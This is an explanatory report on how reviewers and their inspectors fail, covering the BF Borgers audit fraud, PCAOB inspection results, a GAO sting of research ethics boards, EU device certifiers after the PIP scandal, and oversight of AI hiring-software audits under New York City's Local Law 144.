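In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud. The SEC found that the firm had failed to obtain engagement quality reviews, supervise its audits properly or keep proper records of them. At least 1,625 filings and disclosures between January 2021 and June 2023 relied on work that had not received an engagement quality review, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. That was at least 75% of its clients' filings that used the firm's audits and reviews.

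*SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud*, Winston & Strawn's summary of the SEC's order, reports that one employee of the firm used several people's usernames to sign off all of an audit's working papers within seconds, so the finished file would have shown the names of a whole team. The firm also documented planning meetings that never took place.

The review had no organisational independence because there was no second person to do it. BF Borgers also depended on fees from the companies it audited, though the SEC's findings concern work the firm failed to do rather than favours to particular clients.

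Each client's audit committee, the directors who hire and oversee the auditor, could have asked who did the engagement quality review and spoken to that person. The PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, provided outside oversight. SEC staff eventually uncovered the scheme, and the charges came more than three years after the start of the period they covered.

BF Borgers and its owner agreed to pay $14 million, and the SEC permanently barred them from practising before it. They neither admitted nor denied the findings, CFO Dive reported. Companies that had relied on the firm needed a new auditor for financial information in any filing from 3 May 2024 onwards, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Charges Now-Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024), so even those with honest accounts had to pay for a proper audit.

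### Which tests would have worked, and when

These four cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they became known only through an enormous loss, leaked records or a government investigation. Nobody has counted the review processes that worked or those that failed unnoticed. The sample probably also favours failures that cost a firm money or involve many people. An insurer's physician who wrongly signs one refusal a week is unlikely to attract press coverage. The cases are more useful for comparing audit tests, although choosing the right test is much easier when the fault is already known.

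| Case | Test likely to expose the problem | When it could have worked | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Longer back-testing and an independent recalculation | Before approval in January 2012 | April 2012 |
| Cigna (reported) | Time per case | After the first few batches | March 2023, more than a decade after the system began |
| UnitedHealth (alleged) | Inspection of staff targets, then blind re-review of ended stays | When managers set the target | 2023 |
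| BF Borgers | Access logs, and an interview with the named reviewer | After the first unreviewed audit report | May 2024 |

The Cigna test takes the least work, and the UnitedHealth test takes more. A written target would show that coordinators had a reason to follow the program, but not that any patient left too early. To establish that, physicians with no tie to NaviHealth would have to do a blind re-review of a random sample of ended stays. An auditor could also compare the actual lengths of stays with the predicted lengths. Patients recover at different speeds, so if stays repeatedly ended within hours of the predicted time, the prediction was probably influencing the decision.

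Planted errors would have helped in some of these cases, but at BF Borgers there was often no reviewer to test. A few invented but valid claims in a batch of 50 would have exposed a Cigna physician who refused the whole batch. JPMorgan could have given its model reviewers a spreadsheet with a deliberate mistake.

Most of these tests require internal records, and the people who controlled those records had little reason to run the tests. Cigna's managers had dashboards of their physicians' handling times but reportedly used them to encourage speed. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case needed more than two years and a court order to get incentive records that an internal auditor could have requested on the first day, although an auditor who reported to the executive responsible for the target might not have asked for them.

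BF Borgers signed its papers within seconds. A more careful firm could have spread the signatures over a fortnight and fooled an auditor who had the records and checked when they were signed. An auditor who redid one of BF Borgers' audits from the client's bank statements and invoices would not have depended on the signatures.

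## What happens when the checkers are themselves inspected

Outside inspections have found serious faults in audit firms, research ethics boards, device certifiers and a city regulator, and some reviewers closed or lost their authority as a result. But inspectors usually see few cases and rarely choose them at random, so their findings don't reliably show how often reviewers fail. Politicians can also weaken the inspectors, and the US audit board lost most of its members and part of its budget in 2025 and 2026. Firms that audit AI systems have been inspected the least.

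### Audit firms

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and firms that audit fewer at least once every three years. Inspectors review selected audits and record a deficiency if the auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The client's accounts may still be correct, just as a payment may be sound even if the payments officer released it without checking.

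The PCAOB published its latest reports on the six largest audit firms in August 2026. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits that were deficient.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
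| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Their combined rate fell from 26% to 8% in two years.

These rates do not estimate the share of all audits that are deficient, because the board selects most audits for inspection based on risk and only some at random. Risk-based selection also makes it hard to compare years. Suppose that 40% of risky audits and 4% of ordinary ones are deficient. If 45% of the inspected audits are risky, the overall rate is about 20%. If only 11% are risky, the rate falls to about 8%, even though no auditor has improved. Such a large change in the mix seems unlikely, but a separate rate for the randomly chosen audits would be a much better guide.

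The Big Four's rate has moved sharply before, from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The firms probably did not become twice as bad in two years, so the inspectors may have become stricter or chosen harder audits. They could equally have become more lenient in 2025.

*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that the firms' latest improvement is suspicious. It calculates that random variation would produce such a change only once in 14,000 times. An audit firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report before the PCAOB, and can then ask the SEC to review the findings. The law keeps both steps confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any findings were removed. The PCAOB had published a staff study of the firms'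 improvement a year earlier, but it offered no explanation this time.

The post calls its suspicion speculative, and there is evidence against it. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. The board's acting chair also reported better preliminary results in 2025, months before the board approved the final reports. A client's audit committee could find out more by asking its auditor for the draft report and any letters challenging it.

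The board's own position makes the question harder to settle. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which appoints the board's members and approves its budget, has since replaced all but one of them. Canadian Accountant reports that the budget fell by 9% and the staff by about 5%. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026), the board completed 28 cases against auditors in 2025 before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five more in the rest of the year.

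In June, Demetrios Logothetis, who became chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in February 2026, outlined plans to revamp its inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board has also proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). This would remove one of the few outside checks on how those firms review their own work. The board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

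Not every change weakens oversight. Prickett (2026) reported in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* that the board created five specialist enforcement units in November. Logothetis also wants a permanent inspection programme for the auditors of brokerage firms by early 2027. A good reason for one is that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

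Some of the best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from countries that blocked inspections by the US audit regulator, the PCAOB. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies according to whether the PCAOB could inspect them. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The countries differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more willing to report problems.

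### An invented device and three ethics boards

In the United States, a research ethics board, officially called an institutional review board, must approve most medical studies on people before they begin. Many boards belong to universities or hospitals. Others are independent companies that charge fees to review researchers' studies, much as independent review organisations charge fees to review insurers' refusals.

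GAO tested three of these companies' review boards by submitting a fake study, in effect a seeded error. According to *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), GAO investigators invented a company and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant risk. The investigators wrote a vague study plan, forged a researcher's medical licence, and chose boards that asked for relatively little initial paperwork.

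One board, Coast IRB of Colorado, approved the study unanimously after asking for little more than simpler language in the consent form. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told Coast that the FDA had cleared the device, and Coast did not search the FDA's public database, which had no record of the device.

The other two boards asked questions that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer. One wanted the results of animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A member of one board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", but none of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

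One approval in three attempts is weak evidence of how often ethics boards fail. Even if GAO had chosen the boards at random, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 1% to 91%. The test is more informative about incentives. All three boards were commercial reviewers with a reason to please customers, yet two of them were very tough on this customer and withheld approval. Financial dependence may have contributed to Coast's approval, but it cannot fully explain it.

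The investigators also tested the government's check on the boards. They registered a fake ethics board with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), using a mailbox as its address, and the department added it to its online directory. After they advertised "Fast Approval!", a real company sent the fake board a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. HHS also accepted the fake board as the reviewer for the fake device company.

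Three HHS employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month. Officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information in them was true, and that further checks would not be worthwhile even with more resources. They expected any deception to emerge when an applicant sought federal money. But staff at one of the boards that rejected the study said the department's approval number had made the fake company look credible.

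The test quickly ended Coast's business. The FDA sent it a warning letter, and Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, according to Koustas's *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (2009). Coast then decided to close and move about 300 active trials to "other accredited IRBs", according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* (2009). The word "other" suggests that Coast itself had private accreditation when it approved the invented device. HHS responded to the test by adding a notice to its website that registration does not mean it has evaluated a board's competence, which leaves that evaluation to others.

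GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that federal inspectors visited few of the roughly 2,300 US boards. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA made about 133 inspections a year, covering roughly 13% of the organisations it oversees. The HHS office for research protections made about seven a year, covering less than 1%.

The FDA found problems that required official action in only 4% of its inspections overall and 7% of its inspections of independent boards. In 52% of its routine inspections, the HHS office found that the board had broken rules. The two agencies use different thresholds, so these rates are not directly comparable. The HHS office probably also finds more because its inspections are longer. It examines 30 to 50 studies and watches a board meeting, while an FDA inspector reads up to three studies.

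Inspectors also worked from inaccurate data. Both agencies consider how many studies a board reviews when they choose which boards to inspect. One organisation with eight boards had reported its combined total for each board, so it appeared to review eight times as many studies as it did. Independent boards reviewed 48% of the drug research in GAO's data by 2021, up from 25% in 2012, yet neither agency considered a board's type when choosing which to inspect.

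After GAO's criticism, the FDA told GAO in 2024 that it would inspect each independent board at least every five years. It said these boards had made up less than 5% of those it selected for inspection. GAO still lists all four of its recommendations as open, and the agencies' latest reported progress dates from mid-2024. One recommendation is to find out whether ethics boards protect people, which neither agency had measured. GAO suggests mock studies, which its investigators used in 2009, as one way to do this.

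### Device certifiers after the PIP scandal

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Up to 400,000 women received its implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had issued the certificate PIP needed.

According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), the fraud lasted until 2010 because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and notified bodies always announced their inspections in advance, although the law allowed surprise visits. Investigators became suspicious only because doctors reported that implants were rupturing unusually often. A certifier that examines what a manufacturer chooses to show on an agreed date is in a similar position to a payments officer who reads only the agent's summary.

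Before February 2012, each EU country supervised its own notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices, and standards varied widely. That month, the Commission and national governments agreed to assess these bodies with joint teams from several countries. By October 2013 the teams had audited 12 bodies, and authorities had sanctioned at least five, according to *Notified bodies dropping like flies* (Maxwell, 2013). Three lost their authority to certify general medical devices. Participation was voluntary at first, so the 12 were not a random sample, but a failure rate this high was alarming for organisations that governments had already approved.

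The results helped the EU to introduce compulsory joint assessments, which the European Commission's *PIP action plan* traces to a 2013 regulation. The number of notified bodies for general medical devices then fell from 73 to 63 in a year, Clinica reported in *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015). The director of their trade association attributed the general decline to tighter regulation and the greater competence now required of them. Some merged and others chose to stop certifying devices, as Swissmedic's *Intensified surveillance of medical devices* (2015) also noted, so authorities did not expel all ten.

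This is stronger evidence of an effect than the inspection of US ethics boards has produced, because weak certifiers left the market. It does not show that the remaining certifiers would catch another fraud like PIP's. EU law now requires notified bodies to make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years, which is the change most relevant to that fraud.

Patients also went to court. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU held that notified bodies had had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after France recalled the implants.

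### Who inspects AI auditors

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that require an outside audit of AI. An employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences in results by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and the city does not license auditors. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

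In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department that enforces the law had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

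The Comptroller's staff also made test complaints about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline. The department relied heavily on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls never reached it, so a low number of complaints did not show that employers were obeying the law. The department had failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

Re-reviewing 32 published audits and making some telephone calls is much cheaper than investigating employers, and it revealed a great deal about the regulator. It revealed less about the private auditors, because a published summary can contain every required figure even if the auditor used poor data. Judging the audit itself would require repeating the tests.

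The law covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by claiming that recruiters make the decisions and treat the score as one factor among several. Adding a nominal human reviewer could remove the independent check on the software. The audit rules also do not require anyone to check whether recruiters ever disagree with the software.

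The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but an earlier case suggests that this may take time. By April 2026, the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on how it governs its own use of AI, according to City & State (2026). City agencies still self-reported which AI tools they used.

Most banks and insurers are more likely to encounter a voluntary system. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and private certifiers audit firms against it. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets requirements for the certifiers themselves, such as how competent their auditors must be. National accreditation bodies check certifiers against such standards. Britain's is UKAS, which the government appoints, while the main one in the United States, ANAB, is a private non-profit. Accreditation bodies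 from different countries then evaluate one another, which resembles Hurwicz's circle of guards.

A certifier can often sell certificates without accreditation, so a bank that relies on a supplier's certificate should ask who accredited the issuer. It should also ask what the certificate covers. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* points out that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the management system and does not test whether human oversight of a specific model works. EthicAI benefits from this argument because it sells assessments of individual AI uses, but the distinction is sound. Power similarly argues that auditors often examine a firm's systems instead of the activity itself.

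### Where each chain ends

| Reviewer | Who inspects it | How inspectors choose | Who stands at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | PCAOB | Mostly by risk, with some random picks | SEC, then Congress |
| Research ethics board | FDA and HHS | By size, past findings and complaints | Congress, which GAO advises |
| Notified body | National authority and joint EU teams | All bodies that seek designation | EU legislators and the courts |
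| Auditor of hiring software | Nobody directly; the city reviews published results | By complaint, plus the 32 companies reviewed | State Comptroller, then voters |
| Certifier of AI management | Accreditation body, if the certifier seeks accreditation | All certifiers that apply | Other accreditation bodies |

A legislature has the most power to repair a failing system, but its attention is intermittent. Members of Congress requested both GAO investigations of ethics boards, yet most of the problems GAO found in 2009 concerned a registration system that HHS had run for years without checking the information in it. Congress also came close to abolishing the audit board it had created. GAO and the Comptroller can expose a failure but must leave the fix to the agency that failed.

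Courts can order compensation, which neither of those auditors can do. But somebody must first suffer harm, discover it and pay for a lawsuit.

Peer accreditors know the work well and return regularly. However, checking one another encourages leniency, and failing a colleague could also damage trust in every accredited certificate. Their assessments are less public than the PCAOB's reports, so outsiders are unlikely to notice if standards fall.

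### Public inspection or private accreditation

Thorough public inspection takes a lot of money and staff. Listed companies and brokers pay $306 million a year to support the PCAOB. The HHS office for research protections had about 21 staff, only three or four of them in its compliance division. The FDA calculated that visiting every ethics board once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times as many as it does now.

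Under private accreditation, reviewers pay for their own inspection. The main US accreditor of research protection programmes charges about $13,000 to $91,000 at first, depending on the number of studies, and then about $6,000 to $28,000 a year. This saves governments money but makes the accreditor financially dependent on the reviewers it inspects.

Whether public or private auditors have the more suitable expertise depends on the task. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares how nine industries, including aviation and nuclear security, divide auditing between governments and private firms. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could harm many people, where safety claims were costly to verify, and where auditors needed sensitive information. Private firms could add staff and specialist skills more quickly. For advanced AI, the paper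 recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests and supervise private auditors for much of the rest, which could require hundreds of public employees. The study did not measure how well each industry's audits worked, so it is better evidence of how governments divide auditing than of how they should divide it.

Private reviewers and public inspectors can both be captured, meaning that they come to serve those they check. A private reviewer is vulnerable because it can lose customers. Coast advertised the speed of its reviews, and investors have since bought and merged many of its former competitors. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023) argues that private equity ownership has worsened conflicts of interest. A public inspector has no customers to lose, but others control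 its budget and leadership. The audit board's recent history suggests that this control can change an inspector faster than commercial pressure changes a certifier.

Publishing results offers some protection in either case. Outsiders noticed the improbable improvement in the Big Four's results only because the PCAOB has to publish a report on every inspection. Langenbucher wants firms that check AI to disclose their testing methods in aggregate, and their clients to set up bodies like audit committees to oversee the relationship. An insurer's committee could then ask a certifier how many seeded errors the physicians had caught, and look for another certifier if this one had not checked.

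Governments could also let private accreditors do the routine work, then run their own tests on a small random sample of reviewers. By the same arithmetic as for the payments officers, if 59 randomly chosen ethics boards all refused a dangerous mock study, the FDA could be confident that fewer than 5% of boards would approve one like it. The FDA has typically made more than twice that many inspections in a year. The most common faults in its letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.
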